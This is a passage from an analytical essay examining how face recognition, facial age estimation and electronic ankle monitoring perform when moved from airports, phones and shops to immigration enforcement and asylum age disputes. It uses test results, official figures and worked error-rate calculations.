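### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

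Phones, airport gates and police apps all match faces in roughly the same way. An algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a *similarity score*. The operator or manufacturer chooses a *threshold*, and any pair of photographs that scores above it counts as a match.

*Verification* compares one face with one stored record to check that someone is who they claim to be. Face ID does this. *Identification* compares one face with every record in a database, known as the *gallery*, to find out who someone is.

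Face recognition can go wrong in two ways. A *false match* links a person to someone else's record, while a *miss* fails to link them to their own. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, makes false matches rarer and misses more common. A phone maker can set a strict threshold because after a miss the owner spends a few seconds entering a passcode. Bad photographs make the threshold harder to choose, since blur or poor light lowers even the correct match's score.

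A search can also run without a threshold. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), from the US standards institute NIST, calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and one with a higher threshold "identification". In an investigation, the algorithm returns the most similar records, however weak the similarity, and a human examiner decides whether any of them is right. If the person is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong.

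### Paid volunteers at a simulated checkpoint

Since 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run trials called Biometric Technology Rallies at a test facility in Maryland. Companies supply cameras and matching algorithms, which the testers try in combination. The volunteers are paid, according to Biometric Update's *Hundreds of participants test high-throughput systems for DHS biometrics rally* (2019), and they give informed consent. In 2020 the volunteers used a mock-up of the self-service kiosks that passengers go through to leave an airport. Each system had to photograph the volunteer and match the picture to one already on file.

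That year's rally tested 60 combinations of camera and algorithm on 582 volunteers, with and without masks. *DHS Test Shows Biometrics Work With Face Masks* (Seffers, 2020) reports that the median combination identified about 93% of volunteers without masks and about 77% with them, while the best identified about 100% without masks and about 96% with them. This tests premise 3 directly, because the people and equipment stayed the same and only the mask-wearing changed. A buyer who relied on the unmasked results would have slightly overestimated how well the best system worked on masked faces, and greatly overestimated the typical one.

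At the 2022 rally, 575 volunteers walked through in small groups, and the cameras had to ignore bystanders who had not opted in. The best combination identified 97% of the people in groups of two or four, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching* reports that 17 of the 40 combinations reached DHS's 95% threshold and none reached its goal of 99%.

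The rallies also measure volunteers' skin tone, using a calibrated instrument rather than self-description. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022) reports that the systems correctly matched 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of those with darker skin in 2021. In 2022 the figure for darker-skinned volunteers was 91.4% in groups of two and 88.8% in groups of four. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) found effects of skin tone in 85 of 158 combinations tested over several rallies. The top systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, so the gap can be avoided, but an average across all volunteers would hide the gap.

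Conditions can also widen the gap between racial groups. At the 2020 rally, the best systems identified every unmasked volunteer of every race. When volunteers wore masks, even the top systems identified fewer than 95% of Black volunteers but at least 95% of white ones, according to AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021). Yevgeniy Sirotin, the test facility's technical director, suggested that a bright white mask against darker skin disrupts the contrast a camera uses to find a face. So an agency can't assume that a gap measured at a kiosk will be the same size elsewhere.

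Most errors came from the cameras. In 2021 about three quarters happened while the system was taking the photograph, and in 2022 the testers attributed 97% to the camera. Arun Vemury, who directed the DHS biometrics centre, said the problem is often lighting rather than image resolution. An agency that moves a matching algorithm from an airport kiosk to an agent's phone replaces the camera, the source of most errors, so Premise 2 can be true of the algorithm but false of the system as a whole.

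Vemury and Sirotin say such tests aim to address technical risks before deployment in a specific setting and to direct engineers to the main causes of error. The rallies do this well because they include the camera, which a test of algorithms alone leaves out, and show which systems fail some groups more than others. They are less useful for predicting error rates elsewhere. By the rule of three, even a perfect score among 582 volunteers is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.5%, and that limit applies only to people like the volunteers at a kiosk like the one in Maryland. Paid volunteers also have good reason to follow instructions, including where to look.

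Another limitation of the headline figures is that they mainly measure misses, because they give the share of volunteers whom a system linked to a photograph already on file. At an airport, a miss holds up the queue while an officer checks a passport. On the street, the error most likely to get someone wrongly detained is a false match, and a test on a few hundred volunteers gives very little information about how often false matches occur in a search of millions of records.

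### Posed photographs and the rest

NIST, by contrast, tests algorithms on very large collections of existing photographs. Sirotin compares this to racing cars across the Bonneville salt flats to see which is fastest, and compares a rally to finding out which vehicle is best for delivering packages in town.

The kind of photograph matters here too. In one NIST evaluation of algorithms submitted in November 2018, about four fifths of the images were "reasonably well-controlled" portraits (26.6 million, of 12.3 million people). The rest were 3.2 million webcam images, 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs, and 200,000 side views. A photograph that an agent takes of someone in the street is more like the images in these smaller collections.

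Results on posed photographs are very good. NIST simulated 567 flights with 420 passengers each, and each of seven algorithms would have let 99.5% of passengers board at the first attempt (Biometric Update, *NIST testing suggests best face biometrics algorithms for flight boarding already meet …*). With larger galleries, only some algorithms met the standard, including some from NEC, whose matching technology the street app Mobile Fortify uses. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a rival supplier, announced that it came first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one against a gallery of 12 million identities. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

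These results alone don't establish how accurate face recognition is on unposed photographs. The tests with masked volunteers in Maryland show that a typical system can quickly lose accuracy when a face is partly hidden, even if the person is standing still and facing the camera. NEC's good test results also don't establish how well its technology works on the street. ICE's public description of Mobile Fortify names NEC but gives no algorithm version, threshold or error rate, so outsiders can't tell which of the company's test results, if any, apply.

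The relevant factor for premise 3 is how much control the operator has over the picture, which coercion does not necessarily reduce. People have no choice about sitting for a mugshot, but a police officer has usually arranged the light and told them to face forward. A tourist laughing in a friend's snapshot is a willing subject but much harder to match. A coercive deployment can therefore have better photographs than a consumer one if they are taken in a booking room rather than on a dark pavement.

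### Larger databases and more strangers

Even with perfect lighting, a search of many records is riskier than a comparison with one. Let *f* be the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. If a search covers *N* records, all belonging to other people, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small.

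Apple puts Face ID's false match rate at under one in a million, which is excellent for a phone that compares each face with one record. If a system with a false match rate of one in a million searched a gallery of 420 airline passengers, it would falsely match a stranger about once in 2,400 searches. In a gallery of 12 million, it would produce about 12 false matches per search. Large searches therefore need far stricter thresholds.

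A hypothetical matcher with an *f* of 1 in 10 billion has a 0.12% chance of a false match when it searches 12 million records, and about an 11% chance when it searches 1.2 billion. The government databases that Mobile Fortify draws on hold about 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

How much harm this causes depends on who gets scanned. Suppose agents scan 10,000 people, and the matcher finds 90% of those who are in the gallery. For simplicity, assume that only people outside the gallery can be falsely matched.

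| Share of people scanned who are not in the gallery | Correct matches | False matches, 12 million records | False matches, 1.2 billion records | Share of matches that are false, 1.2 billion records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,550 | about 1 | about 57 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 4,500 | about 6 | about 565 | 11% |
| 90% | 900 | about 11 | about 1,018 | 53% |

In the bottom row, a match in the larger database is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. In the top row, the same matcher at the same threshold is wrong in less than one in a hundred matches. Adding strangers makes a match less reliable because more people can only be matched falsely and fewer can be matched correctly.

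Conditions at an airport gate are close to those in the top row, and the gallery is usually tiny because the airline knows who has booked the flight. On a street corner, there is no passenger list to narrow the gallery.

The calculation is crude, and some of its simplifications favour the critics. A bigger gallery will usually contain more of the people scanned, which moves a deployment up the table as well as to the right. Many of the 1.2 billion images must be of the same people, a single search need not cover all of them, and developers can adjust scores to allow for the size of the gallery. Other simplifications make the system look better than it would be. The calculation treats comparisons as independent, although relatives resemble each other, and it ignores the chance that someone in the gallery is matched to the wrong record. None of the percentages is an estimate for Mobile Fortify.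 The table does show that to work out how far to trust a match, an agency needs to know the size of the gallery and roughly how many of the people it scans are in it, as well as the algorithm's accuracy.

### Mobile Fortify

Before 2025, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) mostly used biometric identity checks at ports of entry, where travellers arrive one at a time, carrying documents, in a place built for inspections. The Mobile Fortify app extended the matching technology to people ICE agents encounter inside the country. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register of the department's AI systems, lists 20 May 2025 as the date the app went into operation.

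The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes in US immigration policy, summarises an internal DHS privacy document on the app. An agent photographs the person, and the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the agent can use the phone's camera to capture fingerprints, which the system compares with the government's largest biometric database. According to the document, agents can use the app on anyone, regardless of citizenship, and people cannot refuse a scan. Photographs are kept for 15 years even if they match nothing.

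The matching service used at airports is now also used on the street, but almost everything else about its use is different. The agent, rather than a fixed camera, controls how the picture is taken. The person may be frightened, moving or looking away, and may never have given the government a photograph. Premise 3 concerns these conditions, and the record from airport gates provides little evidence about them.

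A lawsuit alleges that ICE had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times by February 2026. Assessing the app's safety also requires a count of its errors. If it returned a wrong name once in every thousand uses, it would have misidentified about 100 people, and at one in a hundred, about 1,000.

One error documented in some detail occurred in 2025, when agents in Oregon scanned a handcuffed woman during an immigration raid and the app returned two different names. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes testimony by a CBP official that both names were wrong. A single case cannot establish an error rate, and even a very good app will make mistakes over 100,000 uses. But this mistake was unusually easy to spot because the two results contradicted each other. If the agents had scanned her only once, they would have had one plausible name and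 much less reason to doubt it.

The agencies have defended the app partly by saying it is useful. In its inventory, DHS says that agents in the field often have limited information and must consult several systems, and that the app makes identifying people faster. It also mentions protecting victims. These are real advantages, and a correct match might well shorten a stop for a citizen with no documents. When asked about face recognition in public, DHS said it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", which gives outsiders nothing to weigh against the Oregon case.

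ICE told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate, but the inventory describes the output as "possible matches". If the inventory is right, an agent should treat a result as a lead to check. An agent who followed ICE's statement would instead disregard one of the few documents that could expose a false match, and so lose the fallback when it is most needed.

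When DHS published its inventory in January 2026, ICE had been using the app for eight months and had classed it as high-impact. The entry still listed testing before deployment, the impact assessment, independent review, the fail-safe and the appeals process as in progress. ICE also stated that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the underlying models, which CBP owns and operates. CBP may have tested them for its own purposes, but a test at a border crossing would not cover ICE's use on the street.

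Federal rules required agencies to stop using high-impact systems that lacked these safeguards by 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS's July update generally filled in the missing sections for such systems. However, for a licence-plate reader, ICE changed the status back to "pilot" and deleted every entry about safeguards. The article does not discuss Mobile Fortify, so it does not show whether ICE had finished the app's impact assessment by the time of the update.

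Meanwhile, a related app, Mobile Identify, launched for state and local officers who help enforce immigration law. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let them go. An officer who sees only that instruction cannot consider a similarity score or compare a photograph with the person's face. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that by June 2026 some local police also had access to ICE's own face recognition app. It was unclear how the agency would train them, or whether anyone could challenge an erroneous match.

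Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in Kentucky after a face recognition search linked him to a cheque fraud in a bank he had not visited. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, finding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on nothing more than an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling came from a trial court early in the case and concerns a criminal arrest, so it does not decide what ICE may do. Osorio's complaint says that the detective's department already allowed officers to use face recognition only as a source of leads, which, if true, means that a written safeguard did not prevent his arrest.

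### Better algorithms and operational images

Defenders of face recognition can argue that much of the criticism is out of date. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* finds in NIST's historical data that algorithms have become steadily more accurate, and IDEMIA's latest results suggest that they are still improving. An objection based on a 2018 camera or a 2020 median may have little bearing on a system that an agency buys today.

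The error rates are not fixed. Suppose the hypothetical matcher became ten times less likely to confuse two people, without missing anyone more often. In the worst cell of the table, the share of matches that are false would fall from 53% to about 11%. That would spare about 900 people a false match in every 10,000 scans, but about one match in nine would still give the agent a wrong name. An agency could get much the same effect without a better algorithm by searching a gallery a tenth of the size, provided it left out only irrelevant records.

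Defenders can also point out that testers have not relied only on volunteers. NIST uses passport, mugshot, border and webcam photographs, and DHS offices supplied image data for its study of flight boarding. These images come from real government operations, and many of the people in them had little choice about posing. They are much better evidence for a border agency than records of people unlocking their phones. They are only partial evidence for a street stop, because officials could control the picture where they were taken, and because a test on stored images leaves out what the agent does next.

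DHS has shown that it can test closer to real conditions. *DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit* (Edwards, 2026) describes a spring 2026 test of face recognition cameras on pedestrians leaving the country over the Progreso International Bridge in Texas. Six companies first demonstrated their equipment in Maryland. DHS chose three systems, two of them from NEC, and had the companies try them in a replica of the crossing before moving to the bridge. There the cameras photographed thousands of people a day at walking pace, in daylight and after dark, including people with hats, sunglasses and umbrellas. Signs told US citizens that they could opt out, but the exit requirement applied to everyone else, so part of the sample could not refuse.

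This is a far better basis for transfer than either the rallies or the portrait collections, because the department changed one thing at a time and finished testing where it meant to use the system. Officials said that the image quality exceeded their expectations, but they gave no figures for misses or false matches, and a clear photograph does not guarantee a correct identification. The pedestrians were also walking past fixed cameras towards a known exit, and no agent was holding them.

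A similar trial of Mobile Fortify would be harder but possible. Agents could use their own phones to scan people in ordinary street conditions, and testers who already knew each person's identity could count how often the app returned a wrong name. The trial would need to include many people who are not in the databases, because a trial of only enrolled travellers would leave out the people most exposed to false matches.

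## Facial age estimation in shops and in asylum cases

Premise 4 is that an error harms the new subjects about as much as it harmed the old ones. Facial age estimation tests this premise well because the software can make the same mistake about the same face in a shop and at a border, with very different consequences. Shops and websites use the software to keep alcohol and adult content away from children, and the UK Home Office plans to use it from 2027 in disputes over whether an asylum seeker is under 18.

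### From a photograph to an age

Developers train the software on huge numbers of photographs of people of known age. It converts each photograph into a set of numbers and learns which patterns go with which ages. Given a new face, it estimates an age, such as 19. Unlike face recognition, it does not search a database or identify the person.

The most common measure of accuracy is *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average gap between estimated and true age:

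MAE = (1/*n*) × Σ |estimated age − true age|

If the software estimates that three 17-year-olds are 15, 18 and 20, it is wrong by two, one and three years, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is two years. According to the Home Office guide, the best MAE on visa photographs in NIST's tests has fallen from 4.3 to 3.1 years. Around ages 16 to 18, even the top systems are wrong by about 2.5 years.

Mean absolute error (MAE) does not measure the direction of errors. An algorithm that adds 2.5 years to the age of every 17-year-old has the same MAE as one that adds 2.5 years for half of them and subtracts 2.5 years for the rest. The first would class all of them as adults, and the second would class only half as adults. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that the ranking of algorithms changes with demographics, image resolution and the age threshold,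 so the best algorithm for a supermarket may not be the best for a border.

### What a wrong answer costs

An adult whom a shop's software misclassifies as a child can still buy wine by showing ID. If the software misclassifies a child as an adult, the shop makes an illegal sale that the child is unlikely to report, so a shop could go years without a complaint even if this happened every day. In an asylum case, misclassifying a child as an adult is the error that most harms the person being assessed.

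*Asylum by Algorithm*, a June 2026 investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, states that children whom officials class as adults often have to share bedrooms with adult strangers and can face detention and removal from the country. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* cites a finding by the Helen Bamber Foundation, a human rights charity, that children as young as 14 had shared rooms with unrelated adults. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) adds that these children lose safeguards in their asylum claims, such as having a responsible adult at the interview. Officers usually make the initial age decision before the child has spoken to a lawyer, and the child cannot appeal it, only seek judicial review.

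Officers already mistake children for adults without software. Britain's "one in, one out" returns deal with France excludes children, but Human Trafficking Search's *94 children mistakenly sent to detention under UK-France migration scheme* reports that later assessments found that 94 of the 304 age disputes recorded between August 2025 and May 2026 involved children. Some had waited weeks in detention. The figures come from a letter that the official monitors of detention sent to the responsible minister. The Independent Monitoring Boards' *Operation Hillmore* explains that the monitors published the letter because they thought the problems were serious enough. A blog post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law gives a charity's count of 174 young people detained under the scheme while their ages were in dispute, 25 of whom the government had removed to France by 24 June 2026. Some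 of those 25 may have been adults, but the charity's count may also be incomplete because it knows only of cases that reached it or similar groups.

Mistaking an adult for a child also does harm, partly to the children in the home or school where the adult may be placed. The rough formula for expected harm omits these children because it includes only harm to the subject. In Ireland, The Journal reports, an average of 57 days used to pass between a supposed child's referral to the state's child and family agency and the finding that the person was an adult. The average has since fallen to about 15 working days. Officers also have reason to doubt some people's claims to be children. The Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026) records that council social workers, who usually have time to look into a person's history, judged 28% of the people they assessed between July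 2025 and March 2026 to be adults.

A simple rule shows how these costs should affect the decision. Let *p* be the probability that someone is a child, *A* the cost of treating a child as an adult, and *B* the cost of treating an adult as a child. Treating the person as an adult has the lower expected cost only when

*p* × *A* < (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / (*A* + *B*)

In a shop, an adult who is wrongly flagged as possibly under 18 loses only the few seconds it takes to find a card, so it makes sense to check anyone with even a small chance of being under 18. This is why a challenge age of 25 works well there. At the border, treating a child as an adult and treating an adult as a child both do far more harm. If the first error is nine times as bad as the second, officers should treat someone as an adult only when the chance that they are a child is below 10%. If the two errors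 are equally bad, the limit is 50%. People will disagree about the ratio, and accuracy tests can't settle it.

Premise 4 therefore fails for both errors, and the shops' generous safety margin doesn't carry over either. That margin causes little inconvenience in shops because customers can prove their age at once with an ID card. The nearest substitute at the border is an assessment by social workers, which can take a few hours or, for a full assessment, an average of up to six to eight weeks. An adult may spend those weeks among children. Someone whom officers have already classed as an adult may not get the assessment unless they or someone else asks for it.

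The Home Office guide calls a face scan "quicker, more convenient and less intrusive" than asking for identity documents. That is a fair description for a customer with a driving licence, but the convenience means little to an asylum seeker without papers, who is not choosing between a scan and a document. Even in shops, the use of the software is less settled than the guide's comparison with everyday life suggests. In August, McConvey (2026) reported in *Home Office provides answers on using digital ID to prove age* that uncertainty remained over facial age estimation despite the department's clarifications on proof of age for alcohol sales.

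### The government's own tests

In April 2026 the minister Lord Hanson told Parliament that the Home Office had tested commercial algorithms on about 2.5 million images of people of known age, across different ethnicities, genders and age ranges (Hanson, *Asylum*, 2026). He did not say where the images came from. In June, Lighthouse Reports, WIRED and The Independent published findings from a leaked internal evaluation dated April 2025. The department had refused to release it under freedom of information law, arguing that officials needed a "safe space" for debate.

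The evaluation covered seven algorithms. According to Lighthouse Reports, most of the photographs came from visas and residence permits, and a smaller subset showed asylum seekers. Like NIST's test images, these are official photographs, not consumer data, but visa applicants have documents and time to pose for a decent picture. Only about 500 people in the data had photographs from their first encounter with officials, when disputes over age usually arise.

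Even on this mostly favourable material, the best-performing algorithm estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. Its average error for men and boys from Sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it was 4.6 years. Lighthouse Reports infers that the software could mistake a 14-year-old girl for an adult. An average error doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, so this would not necessarily happen to a typical girl of 14, but the algorithm's tendency to overestimate teenagers' ages makes it more likely. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group whose ages were assessed in 2025.

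The first-encounter photographs were "routinely worse" than later pictures of the same people. The software did poorly on them, and the evaluators could not tell whether the main cause was bad photography or the state of people's health after the journey, which matters because a better camera would fix only the photography. A coalition of children's and refugee organisations similarly says, in a study summarised in EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, that hunger, illness, stress and trauma can all change how old a teenager looks.

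With error rates for each region, an analyst could use the transport formula to adjust for the mix of nationalities among asylum seekers. The formula could not adjust for the effects of a dangerous journey unless enough people in the test had made one. Five hundred people is also a small number to divide by region, sex and age. If 50 of them were girls from Sub-Saharan Africa, and the software classified 30% of those girls as adults, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points.

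Even a larger test would need people whose true ages are known to check the estimates, and the people whose ages officers dispute are mostly those who cannot prove them. WIRED reports that the evaluation, by its own account, relied mainly on high-quality images of documented people, so accuracy may be worse in practice. Testers could partly get around the lack of proof by following people whose documents turn up later, though a teenager whose family can send a birth certificate may differ from one whose family cannot.

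The Home Office nevertheless said that the method had shown "promising performance and accuracy", according to The Independent. It had disbanded a scientific committee on age estimation days before ministers announced the plan in July 2025. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects that the department wanted to avoid its criticism. Cole says officials described the members' expertise as too specialised to be relevant. He replied that the software relies on interpreting biological changes in appearance, and that the committee knew about growth and ageing. His suspicion about the motive is hard to check, but his scientific point seems right, especially if the journey makes people look older.

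### Cognitec's results on border photographs

In a parliamentary answer, the minister Sarah Jones (2026) said Akhter Computers had won the contract, with the German company Cognitec as subcontractor. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* gives the contract's value as £322,000. It is unclear whether Cognitec made the algorithm that performed best in the leaked evaluation, so the best results may be for a product the department did not buy.

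Lighthouse Reports examined NIST's published results for the algorithm that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. One set of photographs came from interviews at an immigration office, with proper lighting and a plain background. Another came from border posts, where officers in a hurry had used a webcam. Cognitec's software estimated that more than a third of the 16-year-olds in the office photographs were 18 or over, and more than two thirds of those in the border photographs.

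The two sets showed different people, so photography may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results give clear reason for caution about premise 3 as well as premise 4. Even the border photographs show people cooperating with the officer, so pictures from a first encounter after a Channel crossing could easily be worse.

The results also varied by region. Across NIST's datasets, the software judged more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa to be adults, compared with less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. Europeans made up less than 2% of the asylum seekers who had their ages assessed in 2025, so accuracy on European faces would do little to improve accuracy for the group as a whole.

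Cognitec replied that every algorithm in NIST's evaluation shows demographic differences, that its own are low for software of similar accuracy, and that image quality often contributes. This may all be true, and it would be relevant to choosing between suppliers, but a rival product's worse performance doesn't help a child at the border.

A stronger objection to the headline figures is that they are based on a challenge age of 18, with no safety margin. Few shops would use the software that way. In its guide, the Home Office says it could allow a margin similar to the one officers already apply, but it doesn't commit to a number.

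### Raising the challenge age

With a higher challenge age, the software classes fewer children as adults but more adults as possible children. Raising the challenge age can also widen the relative gap in errors between groups. Lighthouse Reports found that West African 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely as Eastern European ones to be classed as adults by Cognitec's software with a challenge age of 18, and more than ten times as likely with a challenge age of 24.

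An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the age estimates for 16-year-olds form a bell curve centred on 18.5 in Group A and on 16.5 in Group B, while the estimates for 22-year-olds form one centred on 22. All three curves have a standard deviation of 2.5 years.

| Challenge age | Group A children classed as adults | Group B children classed as adults | Ratio of A to B | 22-year-olds classed as possible children |
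|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 58% | 27% | 2.1 | 5% |
| 21 | 16% | 3.6% | 4.4 | 34% |
| 24 | 1.4% | 0.13% | 10 | 79% |

A child is misclassified only when the estimate is above the challenge age. A bell curve thins out proportionally faster further from its centre, so each year added to the challenge age removes a larger fraction of the remaining errors from the group whose centre is further away. Raising the challenge age from 18 to 21 removes about 73% of Group A's errors and 87% of Group B's.

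Critics who cite the tenfold gap should also mention how much the absolute gap shrinks. Among 1,000 children in each group, Group A has about 305 more errors than Group B at a challenge age of 18, but only about 13 more at 24. If the aim is to protect as many children as possible, 24 is far better for both groups. The ratio still matters because it shows which group has most of the remaining errors. An official might be reassured by an overall error rate well under 1% without realising that nearly all the affected children came from one region.

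The department could set a higher challenge age for some regions than for others. In the example, 26 for Group A gives the same error rate as 24 for Group B. But officers would then treat people differently according to their origin, and someone without papers to prove their age may not be able to prove their origin either.

The last column of the table shows that, with the threshold set at 24, the software would flag about four in five 22-year-olds as possible children. This is manageable in a shop because most of them carry ID. At the border, treating them all as children would place many adults in children's services, or at least in a long queue for social workers.

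### Officers without the software

The Home Office has replied to its critics that officers, not the software, will decide, and that doubt will favour the child. Under current policy, officers may treat an undocumented person who claims to be a child as an adult without further assessment only if two of them independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest they are "significantly over 18". If officers have doubts that fall short of that threshold, the person goes to a local authority as a child. The guide also says that officers who are satisfied from the outset that someone is a child would not use the software.

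These are sensible safeguards, but officers already make many errors with them in place. Of 1,885 people whose first assessment between July and December 2025 found them to be adults, later assessments had found 326 (17%) to be children by April 2026. These errors are the best argument for the software, because even a flawed tool might improve on two officers judging a teenager's age by eye.

The 17% is hard to interpret. It covers all first assessments, most of them by officers but some by social workers. It is also the number of children found so far as a share of all 1,885 people whom the first assessment classed as adults, although only 949 of them had a further assessment and 377 of those were still waiting for a result. Among the 572 with a result, 57% turned out to be children.

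If the pending cases were decided in the same proportions as the completed ones, the total would rise to about 541 children, or 29%. If everyone with a pending case proved to be a child, the total would be 703, or 37%, close to the 700 that the Helen Bamber Foundation gave as a possible total for the six months. Neither calculation includes any children among the 936 people who had no further assessment.

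Applying the 57% to everyone would be just as misleading. People get a second assessment because they, a lawyer, a charity or accommodation staff think the first one was wrong, so the reassessed group probably contains a higher proportion of children than the rest. The same caution applies to a borders inspectorate sample that Jha cites, in which councils later found that 22 of 29 supposed adults were children. Later assessments don't establish anyone's true age either. Social workers have more time and information than officers, but the Home Office points out that no technique can determine age precisely and that the two kinds of assessment use different standards of evidence.

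The Home Office's 17% could not be compared directly with Cognitec's two thirds even if it were perfectly accurate. The 17% is the share of people judged adult who were really children, while the two thirds is the share of 16-year-olds whom the software judged adult. An analyst can't convert one to the other without knowing how many of the people assessed are children.

Suppose the software classes 67% of children and 95% of adults as adults. If half of 1,000 disputed people are children, 335 children and 475 adults get an adult result, and 41% of the adult results are wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 are children, 67 children and 855 adults get an adult result, and 7% of the adult results are wrong. The same software therefore looks much worse than the officers in the first group and much better in the second. To compare them fairly, researchers would have officers and software judge the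 same people, and then establish those people's ages as well as possible.

A comparison of officers alone with officers who can see the software's estimate would be better still, because the department means to use the software that way. Officers with the estimate could do better or worse than either officers or the software alone. Suppose officers would take 40% of disputed 16-year-olds for adults (an invented figure), and the software, with no margin, does so for 67%. If their errors are unrelated and officers treat someone as an adult only when both they and the software classify the person as one, they will misclassify about 27% of these children. If one such classification is enough, they will misclassify about 80%.

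The 27% is optimistic, because the officer and the software judge age from the same face. If exhaustion makes a 16-year-old look 20 to an officer, it may well raise the software's estimate too, and agreement between them would then add confidence but little information. In the worst case, the software would misjudge every child the officers misjudge, and requiring agreement would leave the error rate at 40%. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch warns of *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a computer's output over their own judgement. This bias would push the result towards the 80%. WIRED reports that the Home Office did not answer the magazine's questions about how it would use the software in real conditions.

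The officers' poor record also supports remedies that involve no software. Local Government Lawyer reports that the inspector recommended involving interpreters, social workers and others with relevant expertise as much as possible in the initial decision. That would cost more per person than a scan, but the number of cases is not enormous. In the year to March 2026, 6,420 people had a first age assessment.

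Ministers have at least delayed the rollout. The Home Office's original announcement, *Age assessment checks* (2025), envisaged full use over the course of 2026, but Jones has since made use in 2027 conditional on the results of further tests. The department has asked the National Physical Laboratory to review the test and trial reports independently. As of early December 2026, however, the department does not appear to have published any results from this year's trials. Foxglove, the campaign group behind *Email Shabana Mahmood*, said in October that the department was also refusing to publish its impact assessments. The leaked report is still the best public evidence on first-encounter photographs. It covers about 500 people photographed at that stage, and officials finished it before they had chosen a supplier.

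## Electronic monitoring and errors that repeat

A border officer scans an asylum seeker's face once, or at most a few times. An ankle monitor checks its wearer day and night, often for more than a year, so even a rare fault has many chances to occur. A court or an agency sets the number of chances (*n* in the rough formula for expected harm) for the wearer.

### From a weak signal to an alleged breach

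The simplest tags use radio. The wearer has a transmitter on one ankle, and a receiver in the home detects whether it is in range. A GPS tag tracks the wearer everywhere. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, a GPS tag finds its position around the clock from satellites, phone towers or Wi-Fi, and raises an alert if the wearer tampers with it.

A GPS system checks the wearer's position against the conditions a court or agency has set, such as a curfew or a forbidden area. In England and Wales, an apparent breach sends an alert to a 24-hour centre run by the contractor Serco, which notifies the police, the probation service or the Home Office, according to the National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026).

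Several ordinary faults can look like a breach. Satellite signals that bounce off a building take longer to arrive, so the tag miscalculates its position, which is one cause of *drift*. *Not an alternative* (Sanders, 2023) mentions a man in Milwaukee whose monitor placed him in the middle of Lake Michigan, but a much smaller error can show someone in the street when they are in their bedroom. Thick walls can block the signal, and the operator then can't tell whether the wearer is asleep indoors or has run away.

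A flat battery has the same effect. BI's *Location Tracking*, the manufacturer's description of one ankle monitor, lists a battery life of up to 60 hours and a recharging time of under two hours. RFK Human Rights, a group that is suing over the monitors, describes a man who must lie still for 30 to 50 minutes every day to charge his. Clerical errors can also cause false alerts. If a clerk mistypes an address, a person who stays at home as ordered can appear to be breaking curfew.

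Consumer devices have many of these faults too. A driver whose satnav shows the car in a river can see the error and keep driving, or restart the phone or ask someone for directions if the map keeps failing. The hardware is also related. CJTEC, an American programme that reviews criminal-justice technology, notes that advances in consumer electronics and wearables are extending what supervision tracking devices can do. So premise 2, that the system is the same, may be partly true of the components.

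*False alarms*, by Chapman and Frazier, describes a video in which a sheriff's officer in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, compares a faulty home beacon to a mobile phone in a dead spot. The beacon is meant to make up for poor GPS reception. The comparison to a consumer device is a reasonable description of the fault, but the man whose beacon had failed was in handcuffs, which the officer's colleague was removing.

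### A small error rate over a long time

The formula for false matches in a large gallery also works for repeated days. If each day independently carries a chance *p* of a false alert, the chance of at least one in *d* days is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1%. A tester who put tags on ten volunteers for a day would have a 90% chance of seeing no false alerts. But 26% of people who wore the tag for 30 days would have at least one, as would 97% of those who wore it for a year.

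US immigration authorities often monitor people for longer than that. *Understanding experiences with compulsory immigration surveillance in the U.S.* (Owens, Eiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an average enrolment of 651 days as of March 2025. Over that time, a wearer with a 1% daily risk of a false alert would expect false alerts on six or seven days. For the chance of any false alert to stay below 5%, the daily risk would have to be less than about 1 in 12,700. A short trial with a few dozen volunteers could not show that the risk was that low.

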